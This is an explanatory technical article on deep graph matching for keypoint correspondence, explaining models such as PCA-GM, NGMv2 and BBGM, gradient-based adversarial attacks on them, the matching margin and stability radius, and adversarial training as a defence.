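# Adversarial training for graph matching and keypoint correspondence models

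## What do graph matching models do, and what is adversarial training?

Graph matching is the problem of pairing the nodes of one graph with the nodes of another so that paired nodes are similar and have similar connections. In computer vision, the nodes are usually keypoints, which are marked locations in an image, such as the tip of a dog's ear. A graph matching model takes two images with their keypoints and outputs a one-to-one correspondence between the keypoints. Visual tracking, action recognition and 3D reconstruction use these correspondences. Since 2018, most new graph matching models have been deep networks.

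Adversarial training prepares a network for inputs that have been deliberately altered. For each training input, an algorithm looks for a small perturbation, within a set limit, that raises the network's loss, and the network then learns from the perturbed input. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which output one label per image. For graph matching, most of the direct evidence comes from one study, *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (2022). In it, Ren, Bao and colleagues showed that attacking the keypoint positions and the graph built from them greatly reduces accuracy, and they proposed a training method to counter the attack. They studied three existing models, PCA-GM, CIE and NGMv2.

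### From two photographs to a matching

Suppose the images show two different dogs, and an annotator has marked the same ten points on each. The model receives the pixels and the points' coordinates, but not their names, and has to match each point on the first dog to the corresponding point on the second. *Learning Combinatorial Embedding Networks for Deep Graph Matching* (Yan, Wang and Yang, 2019) introduced PCA-GM for this task, named for its permutation loss and cross-graph affinity. Many later models keep its steps in some form.

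The procedure first crops each image to the animal and resizes it to 256×256 pixels. It then builds a graph over the keypoints by Delaunay triangulation, which joins the points into triangles such that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. This tends to connect nearby points and leave distant ones unconnected. Because the edges depend only on the coordinates, moving a keypoint by a few pixels can change which points count as neighbours. One family of attacks exploits this.

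The model then computes a feature vector for each keypoint. Both images go through the same convolutional network, VGG16, initialized with weights trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its intermediate output is a coarse grid with a long vector of numbers in each cell. A keypoint rarely sits exactly on a grid position, so the model interpolates between the surrounding cells. PCA-GM reads vectors from two depths of the network and joins them end to end, because the shallower layer carries more local detail and the deeper one carries more information about the whole object.

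These vectors describe what a point looks like but contain little information about where on the dog it is, and a left ear looks a lot like a right ear. Fey, Lenssen and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Graph Matching Consensus* that matching on local features alone is prone to false matches that resemble the true one locally. The usual remedy is a graph neural network, which updates each node's vector with information from the nodes connected to it. PCA-GM applies one such layer within each graph, then a layer that brings in vectors from similar-looking nodes in the other image, then another layer within each graph. On the Pascal VOC keypoint benchmark, Yan and colleagues found that 54.8% of keypoints were matched correctly without any graph layers, 62.1% with the within-graph layers, and 63.6% once they added the cross-graph layer.

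Now the model can compare points. If keypoint $i$ in the first image has vector $\mathbf{h}_{1i}$ and keypoint $j$ in the second has vector $\mathbf{h}_{2j}$, their affinity, meaning their learned similarity score, is

$$M_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{\mathbf{h}_{1i}^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_{2j}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ is a table of learned weights and $\tau$ is a small constant (0.005 in PCA-GM) that exaggerates differences between scores. With ten keypoints per image this gives a 10×10 table of positive numbers.

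That table is not yet a matching, since two rows may well have their highest score in the same column. Sinkhorn normalisation pushes it towards one. The procedure divides every row by its sum, then every column by its sum, and repeats until both sets of sums are close to 1. Here is a made-up case with two keypoints per image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.20\\0.40&0.60\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.25\\0.33&0.75\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots\to\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.29\\0.29&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

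The result is a soft matching $\mathbf{S}$ that assigns the first keypoint to the first keypoint in the other graph with weight 0.71 and to the second with weight 0.29. Every score affects every entry of $\mathbf{S}$ because each row and column must sum to the same fixed total. The operation uses only sums and divisions, so gradients pass through it and the whole network can be trained end to end.

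At test time, the Hungarian algorithm turns $\mathbf{S}$ into a definite matching by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. The algorithm is exact, and its output is a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Accuracy is the fraction of keypoints matched correctly.

### The permutation loss

Training needs a number that says how wrong the soft matching is. Yan and colleagues compare $\mathbf{S}$ with the true permutation matrix $\mathbf{S}^{gt}$ entry by entry, treating each entry as a yes-or-no question, and add up the cross-entropies:

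$$L_{perm} = -\sum_{i,j}\left(S^{gt}_{ij}\log S_{ij} + (1-S^{gt}_{ij})\log(1-S_{ij})\right)$$

In the two-keypoint example above, the loss is about 1.37 if the true matching is first-to-first and second-to-second, and about 4.95 if it is first-to-second and second-to-first.

GMN, the 2018 network by Zanfir and Sminchisescu that started the line of deep learning work on graph matching, used a displacement loss instead of the permutation loss. The displacement loss averages the positions of all candidate matches, weighted by their scores, and measures the distance from that average to the true point. It can be low even when the match is wrong, because the positions of several wrong candidates can average out to the right place. Yan and colleagues show an image pair in which the correct ear receives a weight of only 0.05. The displacement loss there is 0.070, close to perfect, while the permutation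 loss is 5.139. Replacing the displacement loss in GMN with the permutation loss, with everything else unchanged, raised its accuracy on Pascal VOC from 55.3% to 57.9%.

For an attacker the permutation loss matters too, since it supplies something differentiable to push upwards.

### Quadratic assignment, and why it is hard

The Hungarian step scores each pair of keypoints separately and adds the scores up. Graph matching in the full sense asks for more: if an ear goes to an ear and a nose goes to a nose, the edge from ear to nose in one image should also resemble the edge from ear to nose in the other. The standard way to write this down is the quadratic assignment problem,

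$$\max_{\mathbf{X}}\; \operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{X})^{\top}\mathbf{K}\operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{X})$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ ranges over the $N\times N$ permutation matrices and $\operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{X})$ stacks the columns of $\mathbf{X}$ into one vector of length $N^2$. (When one image has more keypoints than the other, some columns may stay empty.)

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds all the affinities. Each of its rows, and each of its columns, stands for a candidate match such as "$i$ goes to $a$". The diagonal entry $K_{ia,ia}$ is the node affinity between keypoints $i$ and $a$. The off-diagonal entry $K_{ia,jb}$ is the edge affinity between the edge from $i$ to $j$ in the first graph and the edge from $a$ to $b$ in the second. If either of those edges does not exist, the entry is zero, as Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning Combinatorial Solver for Graph Matching*, spell out case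 by case. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\sum_{i,a} K_{ia,ia}X_{ia} + \sum_{(i,a)\neq(j,b)} K_{ia,jb}X_{ia}X_{jb}$$

so a node affinity counts when its match is in the solution, and an edge affinity counts only when both of its matches are.

The products in the second sum make the problem hard. The benefit of matching $i$ to $a$ depends on where $j$ goes, which depends on where everything else goes, so the matches can't be chosen one at a time. Ten keypoints allow 3,628,800 permutations, and 23 keypoints allow about $2.6\times10^{22}$. Without the second sum, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best permutation in polynomial time. With it, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The travelling salesman problem is a variant of this problem.

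NP-hardness describes only the worst case, though. Rolínek, Swoboda and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Graph Matching via Blackbox Differentiation of Combinatorial Solvers*, note that some instances with fewer than 100 nodes are extremely challenging, but that good solvers routinely handle the sparse instances of computer vision with hundreds of nodes. A bigger worry for keypoints is that the affinities in $\mathbf{K}$ may be wrong. The best-scoring permutation can then differ from the true matching, in which case even a perfect solver will return the wrong answer. An attack on the pixels causes this kind of error by corrupting the affinities, without changing the solver.

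### The base models

PCA-GM avoids solving the quadratic problem by using graph layers to encode each graph's structure in its node vectors, which leaves an $N\times N$ linear assignment problem. *Revocable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Affinity Regularization for Outlier-Robust Graph Matching* (2020) describes this as converting the NP-hard problem into linear assignment. That slightly overstates it, because nothing guarantees that the network has encoded the relevant structure in the node vectors. CIE takes the same approach and adds learned edge vectors, along with an attention mechanism, based on the Hungarian algorithm, that stabilises training.

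NGMv2 keeps the quadratic problem. *Neural Graph Matching Network* (Wang, Yan and Yang, 2019) starts from a third graph, the association graph, which has one vertex for each candidate match. Two images with ten keypoints each give 100 vertices. The link between vertex "$i$ to $a$" and vertex "$j$ to $b$" has weight $K_{ia,jb}$, so the association graph is $\mathbf{K}$ drawn as a network. A graph neural network passes information along these links and scores every vertex as match or non-match. Sinkhorn normalisation and the permutation loss then follow as before.

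BBGM, the model of Rolínek and colleagues, puts an unmodified combinatorial solver inside the network. A slight change in the costs usually leaves the best matching unchanged, so the solver's gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used for training. BBGM instead calls the solver a second time on slightly altered costs and uses the difference between the two matchings in place of the gradient. It also introduced a better feature extractor, with a graph network that takes in the relative positions of neighbouring keypoints. NGMv2 adopted this extractor, and the "v2" refers to this upgrade.

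The accuracies below are for SPair-71k, as *GMTR* (2023), a paper on transformer models for graph matching, lists them.

| Model | Where edges enter | Matching step in training | Training loss | Accuracy on SPair-71k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-GM | folded into node vectors | Sinkhorn | permutation loss | 66.0% |
| CIE | folded in, with separate edge vectors | Sinkhorn | permutation loss with Hungarian attention | 73.3% |
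| NGMv2 | association graph built from $\mathbf{K}$ | Sinkhorn | permutation loss | 80.2% |
| BBGM | edge costs given to the solver | combinatorial solver | number of wrong entries | 82.1% |

### The data

Most experiments use two image datasets, Pascal VOC Keypoint and SPair-71k. Pascal VOC Keypoint covers 20 object classes, from aeroplanes to television sets, with 7,020 annotated images for training and 1,682 for testing. The objects vary in scale, pose and lighting, and each matching involves 6 to 23 keypoints. SPair-71k covers 18 classes. Other researchers built it for dense image matching, and Rolínek and colleagues proposed it as a graph matching benchmark because the field lacked hard ones.

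Both collections are slightly easier than a real application because the standard protocol keeps only the keypoints visible in both images, so every keypoint has a true match. Rolínek and colleagues warn that different filtering rules change the difficulty of the test set, which makes scores from different protocols hard to compare.

Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. PCA-GM reached 63.8% on Pascal VOC in 2019. NGMv2 scores 80.4% on unattacked images, according to the supplement of *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (2022). The 2026 entry on ThinkLab's *Think Match* benchmark page scores 83.1% on Pascal VOC and 85.5% on SPair-71k. NGMv2, the strongest model attacked in 2022, is less than three points behind that entry on Pascal VOC, so results about it are still relevant.

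### Matchers that work on detected keypoints

SuperGlue and its faster successor LightGlue also match keypoints, but for a different purpose than the models above. They usually take two photographs of the same physical scene, and the matches are used to work out where the cameras stood or to build a 3D model. The keypoints come from a separate detector rather than an annotator, often by the thousand, and many have no partner because the other camera could not see that spot or the detector missed it. The output is therefore a partial assignment, a term also used in Magic Leap's patent text on a matcher of this design, *Systems and methods for virtual and augmented reality*.

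*Understanding and Optimizing Attention-Based Sparse Matching for Diverse Local Features* (Wang, 2026) describes how these models get their training labels. Known camera positions and depths are used to project each keypoint from one image into the other. Two keypoints count as a true match if each is the other's nearest neighbour after projection and they are less than 3 pixels apart outdoors, or 5 indoors. Attention layers exchange information among the keypoints of one image and between the two images. SuperGlue then applies Sinkhorn normalisation, which LightGlue omits. The usual score is the error in the estimated camera position rather than the share of keypoints matched, so scores for the two kinds of model cannot be compared directly.

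### Adversarial examples

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier that does well on ordinary test images can fail on almost identical ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then offered an explanation and a fast way to produce such images. It describes an adversarial example as an input with a small but deliberately worst-case perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

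Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change inside a network. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ of its $n$ inputs, and the weights have average absolute value $m$. If each input is raised by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowered by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum, which rises by $\epsilon m n$ in total. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 inputs, so even a very small $\epsilon$ can change the sum substantially.

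Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are linear enough. Take a classifier with parameters $\theta$, an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ downhill. The attack holds $\theta$ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and moves the image uphill:

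$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full perturbation budget $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, it changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

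FGSM takes a single step, and its gradient is accurate only close to the starting image. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, its designers wanted speed and not the best possible attack. The natural improvement is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, PGD:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(\theta,x_t,y)\right)\right)$$

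Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, for instance, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit after four steps in one direction, after which it can only stay there or move back. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

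### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on the attacked images, using a loss that weighted the ordinary image and its FGSM version equally. They recomputed the FGSM version throughout training so that the attack always fitted the current network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong, because noise has no consistent direction and mostly cancels out in those long sums. With adversarial training, the error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

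Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form it still has. For a given set of training images, their goal amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_{\infty}\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

where the sum runs over the training images $x$ with their labels $y$, and the condition under "max" lets the perturbation $\delta$ change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. Other limits on the attacker can take the place of that condition. The inner maximisation is the attack: for this image and this network, find the worst permitted perturbation. The outer minimisation is training: choose parameters that keep even the worst case low. In practice one runs PGD on each batch of images, swaps the images for their perturbed versions, and takes an ordinary training step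 on those. An attack with ten steps needs ten extra gradient computations per batch, so the method is expensive.

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image does much damage. But PGD only searches for this maximum and can miss it. To test how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. They did not claim to have ruled out a rare, isolated point with a far higher loss. Proving that no such point exists requires a certificate, which has to come from other methods.

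Their best digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, which were white-box attacks that use the target network's own gradients. Their classifier for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%. Against black-box attacks, which don't use those gradients, the accuracies were above 95% and 64%.

These numbers are now out of date. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys later work, including extra training images from diffusion models, a return to single-step attacks to reduce computation, and many changes to the loss. The min-max objective is still the usual starting point. The open problems it lists include running time, the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and on attacked ones, and catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks abruptly loses its resistance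 to multi-step ones.

In this literature, "adversarial" can also refer to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The word has this meaning in GAMnet, a matching model that, according to *AMatFormer* (2023), combines graph adversarial learning and graph matching in one network.

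## What changes when the output is a matching instead of a label?

The min-max objective applies unchanged to graph matching, but the model inside it differs. A classifier takes one image and outputs the highest-scoring label, while a graph matching model takes two images and chooses among the $n!$ permutations of $n$ keypoints, using each keypoint only once. The output of the algorithm that makes this final choice changes discontinuously with its input.

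### Two images to attack

An attacker can alter the first image, the second, or both. In PCA-GM the score of a keypoint pair, before scaling and exponentiation, is $\mathbf{h}_1^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_2$. If the attack shifts the two feature vectors by $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, the score becomes

$$\mathbf{h}_1^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_2+\mathbf{d}_1^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_2+\mathbf{h}_1^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_1^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{d}_2$$

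For small shifts, the last term is negligible and the contributions of the two images add up. An attack on both images can therefore move a score roughly twice as far as an attack on one with the same limit per pixel. A budget such as 8/255 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to one image or both.

An adversarial perturbation is also specific to the pair of images being matched. One that makes a dog's left ear resemble a second dog's right ear may have no effect when the first dog is paired with a third. Training therefore can't reuse one attacked copy of an image in every pair, and Pascal VOC averages 351 training images per class, or about 61,000 possible pairs.

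### How many ways there are to be wrong

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or fails, but an attack on a matching model can get anywhere from two keypoints to all of them wrong. There are more than 3.6 million ways to mismatch ten keypoints. Of these, 45 swap two keypoints and leave the other eight right, while 1,334,961 get every keypoint wrong.

The number of possible outputs was already a problem before deep networks. In *Learning Graph Matching*, Caetano, McAuley and colleagues (2008) required the true matching of each training pair to outscore every wrong matching by a margin that grew with the number of mistakes. This gives one constraint per wrong matching, which is too many to list, so they searched for the constraint most violated under the current parameters, added it, and repeated. The search maximises the matching's score plus its share of wrong keypoints, so it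 finds a wrong matching that scores highly and has many mistakes. Adversarial training also has an inner maximisation, but it searches over inputs rather than outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has scored three keypoints, a left ear, a right ear and a nose, against the same three in another image:

$$\mathbf{C}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&1\\4&4.5&1\\1&1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The true matching runs down the diagonal and totals 5 + 4.5 + 5 = 14.5. Swapping the ears gives 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, and no other permutation totals more than 7. A row-by-row choice instead gives each keypoint its highest-scoring partner and allows two keypoints to share a partner. A classifier would work this way if it treated each keypoint as a separate image and the columns as labels.

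If the entry in row 1, column 2 increases by 1.2, it becomes 5.2 and exceeds the 5 beside it, so choosing the highest score in each row matches both ears to the right ear. An assignment must be one-to-one, so matching the left ear to the right ear means also matching the right ear to the left ear, which lowers the right ear's score from 4.5 to 4. This swap totals 14.2, less than the original matching's 14.5, so the assignment doesn't change.

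Smaller changes in the right places do more damage. Lower the first two diagonal entries by 0.4 and raise the two competing entries by 0.4:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4.6&4.4&1\\4.4&4.1&1\\1&1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The true matching now totals 13.7 and the swap 13.8, so the assignment picks the swap and gets both ears wrong. The row-by-row choice gets only the right ear wrong, because the left ear's correct partner still has the higher score in the first row, 4.6 against 4.4. The one-to-one rule kept the left ear correctly matched under the first attack, but it causes the left ear's error under the second.

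Some changes to the similarity scores don't affect the assignment, however large they are. Suppose an attack makes the right ear in the second image look more like every keypoint in the first, which adds 2 to every entry in the second column. Picking the best match for each row separately now matches the left ear to the right ear, 6 against 5. But every permutation uses exactly one entry from that column, so all the totals rise by 2 and their order stays the same. To change the assignment, an attack has to change the differences between those totals.

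### The matching margin

The quantity to close is the matching margin, the lead of the best permutation $\mathbf{X}^{*}$ over the runner-up:

$$g=\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}^{*}\rangle-\max_{\mathbf{X}\neq\mathbf{X}^{*}}\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}\rangle$$

where $\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}\rangle$ adds up the scores that $\mathbf{X}$ selects. In the example $g$ is 1.5.

How much must the scores change to close it? Say the attacker can move every score by at most $r$, and consider a rival $\mathbf{X}$ that places $k$ keypoints differently from $\mathbf{X}^{*}$. The two totals share $n-k$ entries, which cancel. That leaves $k$ entries selected only by $\mathbf{X}^{*}$, which the attacker lowers by $r$, and $k$ selected only by the rival, which the attacker raises by $r$. (Moves in the opposite direction are harmless, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020)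 proves.) The lead shrinks by $2kr$ at most, so $\mathbf{X}^{*}$ stays optimal as long as

$$r\le\min_{\mathbf{X}\neq\mathbf{X}^{*}}\frac{\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}^{*}\rangle-\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}\rangle}{2k}$$

Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, proves that this bound is exact and calls the right-hand side the stability radius. In the example it is 1.5/4 = 0.375, so changes of 0.4 were enough. Two different permutations disagree on at least two keypoints, so the radius is never more than $g/4$. The smallest change that alters the matching doesn't always produce the runner-up. A runner-up that trails by 2 and moves two keypoints requires a change of 0.5 per entry, while another matching that trails by 2.4 and moves three requires only 0.4.

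In the row-by-row choice, each row has a radius equal to half the gap between its two highest entries, which is 0.5 for the left ear and 0.25 for the right. The assignment's radius, 0.375, is the average of the two. The same averaging holds for any number of keypoints, so if the correct partner scores highest in every row, the assignment's radius is never smaller than the smallest row radius. When the assignment fails, however, it mismatches at least two keypoints. In the example, the worst perturbation of size 0.3 makes the row-by-row choice mismatch one keypoint and leaves the assignment correct. At size 0.4, the row-by-row choice still mismatches one keypoint, while the assignment mismatches two.

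Larger graphs tend to have smaller margins. Friedlander adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an arbitrary table of scores and shows that, at any fixed level of confidence, the radius is at least of order $\sigma/(n\sqrt{\log n})$. The worst case is a table in which every permutation would tie without the noise, and for such tables the bound is sharp when $n$ is large. By that formula, going from $n = 10$ keypoints to $n = 23$ would shrink the radius by a factor of about 2.7. A trained network's scores are much better separated than noise, so the formula describes a tendency, not the radius of any particular model.

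Two older training rules require a minimum radius, at least when only node scores count. Caetano and colleagues require the true matching to lead a rival that misplaces $k$ of $n$ keypoints by $k/n$, which is the same as a radius of $1/(2n)$. BBGM's loss counts wrong entries, and Rolínek and colleagues noticed that it drops to zero even when the true matching wins by a tiny margin. During training they therefore subtract 1 from the score of each true match, so the true matching has to lead such a rival by $k$, which is a radius of 0.5. The example would fail this test, because subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry gives the true matching a total of 11.5 and the swap 12.

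Neither rule amounts to adversarial training, because an attacker changes pixels or coordinates, and how far that moves the scores depends on the network. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles its radius but also doubles the effect of every perturbation on the scores, so robustness depends on the ratio of the radius to that effect.

Edge affinities give an attacker many more entries to change. Swapping two keypoints with five neighbours each replaces two node affinities and up to ten edge affinities. Ren and colleagues tested the two kinds separately by computing only one of them at a time from images altered by a one-step pixel attack. NGMv2's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 56.1% when only the node affinities came from the attacked images, and to 40.4% when only the edge affinities did. They suspect that attacks on edges have more influence on the graph neural network. The number of edge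 terms may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Finding a gradient

In the example, changing each entry by less than 0.375 leaves the assignment matrix and its accuracy the same. As a function of the scores, accuracy is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. BBGM has to work around this zero gradient in training, and an attacker faces the same problem. FGSM perturbs the image using the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so it would leave the image unchanged.

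Attackers and trainers both need a surrogate loss that has a usable gradient and roughly tracks the real loss. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) notes that in many applications a surrogate such as cross-entropy differs significantly from the loss people care about. In training, this mismatch may lower accuracy by a few points. It is more serious in a robustness test, because an attack that fails due to a poor surrogate makes the model look robust.

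The usual surrogate is the permutation loss, computed on the soft matching before the Hungarian step. With two keypoints it depends on nothing but the margin. Sinkhorn normalisation multiplies whole rows and columns, which leaves the ratio $M_{11}M_{22}/(M_{12}M_{21})=e^{g/\tau}$ unchanged. In the finished table that ratio equals $p^2/(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the weight on each true match. Solving for $p$ and adding up the four entries gives

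$$L_{perm}=4\ln\left(1+e^{-g/(2\tau)}\right)$$

so whatever raises the loss closes the margin.

With more keypoints, the loss sums over all of them, and an attack that follows it may well use its budget on keypoints that are already mismatched. Suppose there are ten keypoints with two confusable pairs, and the formula above applies to each pair. The attack has already flipped one pair, whose true matches are down to a weight of 0.1. Lowering that weight to 0.001 adds 18.4 to the loss but causes no new mismatches. Flipping the other pair, by lowering its weight from 0.9 to 0.4, adds only 3.2 but mismatches two more keypoints.

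The permutation loss can also become flat. With PCA-GM's $\tau$ of 0.005, the three-keypoint scores above would give the wrong ear a weight of about $10^{-65}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero, so the gradient vanishes. Rolínek and colleagues suspected vanishing gradients when they replaced BBGM's solver with Sinkhorn normalisation. They got good accuracy only after raising a small constant, used to prevent division by zero, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$. An attacker can often avoid the problem by computing the gradient with a larger $\tau$.

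CIE, introduced by Yu, Wang and colleagues in *Learning deep graph matching with channel-independent embedding and Hungarian attention*, runs the Hungarian algorithm during training and uses its output to mask the loss, so that the loss concentrates on the pairs that contribute most. This brings the surrogate loss closer to the final decision, but an attacker using this loss gets little or no signal from the masked entries.

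BBGM trains on the Hamming loss itself but replaces the gradient with one computed from a second run of the solver. The Hamming loss counts the entries in which the predicted and true matrices differ, two for every mismatched keypoint, so minimizing it maximizes accuracy. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the gradient method. It adds $\lambda$ times the gradient of the loss to the costs before the second run, then divides the difference between the two outputs by $\lambda$. The result is the exact gradient of a continuous function that has slopes where the original function jumps. A larger $\lambda$ widens the slopes, which gives a useful gradient in more places, but the continuous function then follows the original less closely.

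An attacker can't simply run this in reverse. With the Hamming loss, the added term favors the true matches and penalizes all others. If the model is already right, the second run returns the same matching as the first, so the gradient is exactly zero. This is fine for training, since there is nothing to correct. But most attacks start from a mostly correct matching, and going uphill along this gradient affects only the keypoints that are already wrong, so a model tested this way would appear far more robust than it is.

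The remedy is to flip the sign of the loss before the second run, which lowers the true scores by $\lambda$ and raises the others. The solver then returns a wrong matching as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds the stability radius, 0.375 in the example, and the gradient points towards that matching. If $\lambda$ exceeds 3.5, however, the solver returns a matching that moves all three keypoints in a cycle, which totals only 6 on the original scores and is a very poor target. BBGM sets $\lambda$ to 80, though its scores are on a different scale.

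A third option is to choose a wrong matching $\mathbf{X}'$ and increase $\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}'\rangle-\langle\mathbf{C},\mathbf{X}^{*}\rangle$. This directly closes the margin between the two matchings, and its gradient with respect to the scores never shrinks. The result depends on the target. The attack succeeds at 0.375 per entry when the target is the ear swap but needs 1.42 when it is the cycle, so an attack towards the swap could succeed even where one towards the cycle fails. A tester can find the runner-up exactly by forbidding each pair of the best matching in turn and solving again, which takes $n$ extra runs of the Hungarian algorithm. Ren and colleagues included a targeted attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, which left NGMv2 with far lower accuracy than PGD did in the same number of steps.

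*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) combined the two ideas for structured outputs in general. Its loss multiplies the real task loss by a probability that depends on the score difference between the true and predicted outputs. The task loss is zero when the prediction is right, so the attack targets another output, such as the one with the second-highest score. The paper tested this on human pose estimation, where a network locates body joints in a photograph. Attacks with this loss reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero in about 100 steps, while attacks with the network's own training loss had not done so after 300. Pose networks have no one-to-one rule, so the numbers don't transfer to graph matching, but testing only with the training loss is probably risky there too.

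Relaxing the one-to-one rule gives another kind of surrogate. *Graph Matching with Bi-level Noisy Correspondence* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the best assignment's score minus the true assignment's score. Letting several keypoints share a partner and smoothing the maximum turns this difference into a standard contrastive loss, which the paper applies to rows and columns. The loss works well for training, but an attack on it can fail in the same way as the first attack on the three-keypoint example, by making a wrong partner score highest in a row without changing the assignment.

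### Keypoints right, or matchings right

The usual accuracy score counts correctly matched keypoints. A stricter measure would count a pair of images as correct only if every keypoint is matched correctly. Because the matching is one-to-one, a pair that fails the stricter measure has at least two wrong keypoints. If $n-1$ of the $n$ keypoints were right, the last one would have only its true partner left.

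Suppose a model matches 90% of keypoints correctly on pairs with ten keypoints each, an average of one error per pair. Because matchings are one-to-one, a pair with any errors has at least two, so at least half of the pairs are matched perfectly. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the pairs, 90% are matched perfectly. With the same keypoint accuracy, then, anywhere from 50% to 90% of matchings can be entirely correct. Without the one-to-one rule, every pair could contain a single error, and the lower limit would be zero.

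The supplement by Ren and colleagues shows one randomly drawn image pair for each of ten classes, with the number of correct matches on each. Added up, these pairs contain 79 keypoints:

| Model and input | Keypoints right | Pairs entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| NGMv2, unattacked | 71 (90%) | 6 of 10 |
| NGMv2, pixels attacked | 27 (34%) | 0 of 10 |
| NGMv2, pixels and keypoint coordinates attacked | 13 (16%) | 0 of 10 |
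| Their defended model, pixels and coordinates attacked | 63 (80%) | 6 of 10 |

The defended model under attack gets noticeably more keypoints wrong than NGMv2 does without an attack, but the two get the same number of whole matchings right, because ten of the defended model's 16 errors fall in a single pair of people. Ten pairs are too few to estimate either rate, but they are enough to show that the two measures can give different results for how much a defence has recovered. The permutation loss is a sum over entries, so training on it optimizes keypoint accuracy, and a model could improve its average without reducing the number of matchings that contain an error.

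### When the true matching still holds

Adversarial training gives the altered input the original label, which makes sense only if that label is still correct. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) says the biggest obstacle to attacking language parsers and taggers is that outputs are sensitive to small changes in the input. Changing a word can change the correct parse, and the method uses separate reference models to evaluate the outputs.

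When the output is a matching, some changes to the input also change the correct answer. If someone lists the second image's keypoints in a different order, the columns of the true permutation matrix must be reordered to match, and a model that kept its old output would be wrong. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, define robustness for such tasks by undoing the known transformation before comparing outputs. They also prove that ordinary robustness is enough when the model has the same symmetries as the task. PCA-GM has the required symmetry for keypoint order because its layers process every keypoint the same way.

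Pixel attacks are fairly unlikely to make the labelled matching wrong. A change of 8/255 per pixel value doesn't move keypoints such as ears, so the labels stay as accurate as they were before the attack. Some labels are wrong to begin with because, as Lin and colleagues point out, annotators misplace or confuse keypoints when part of the object is hidden or hard to recognise.

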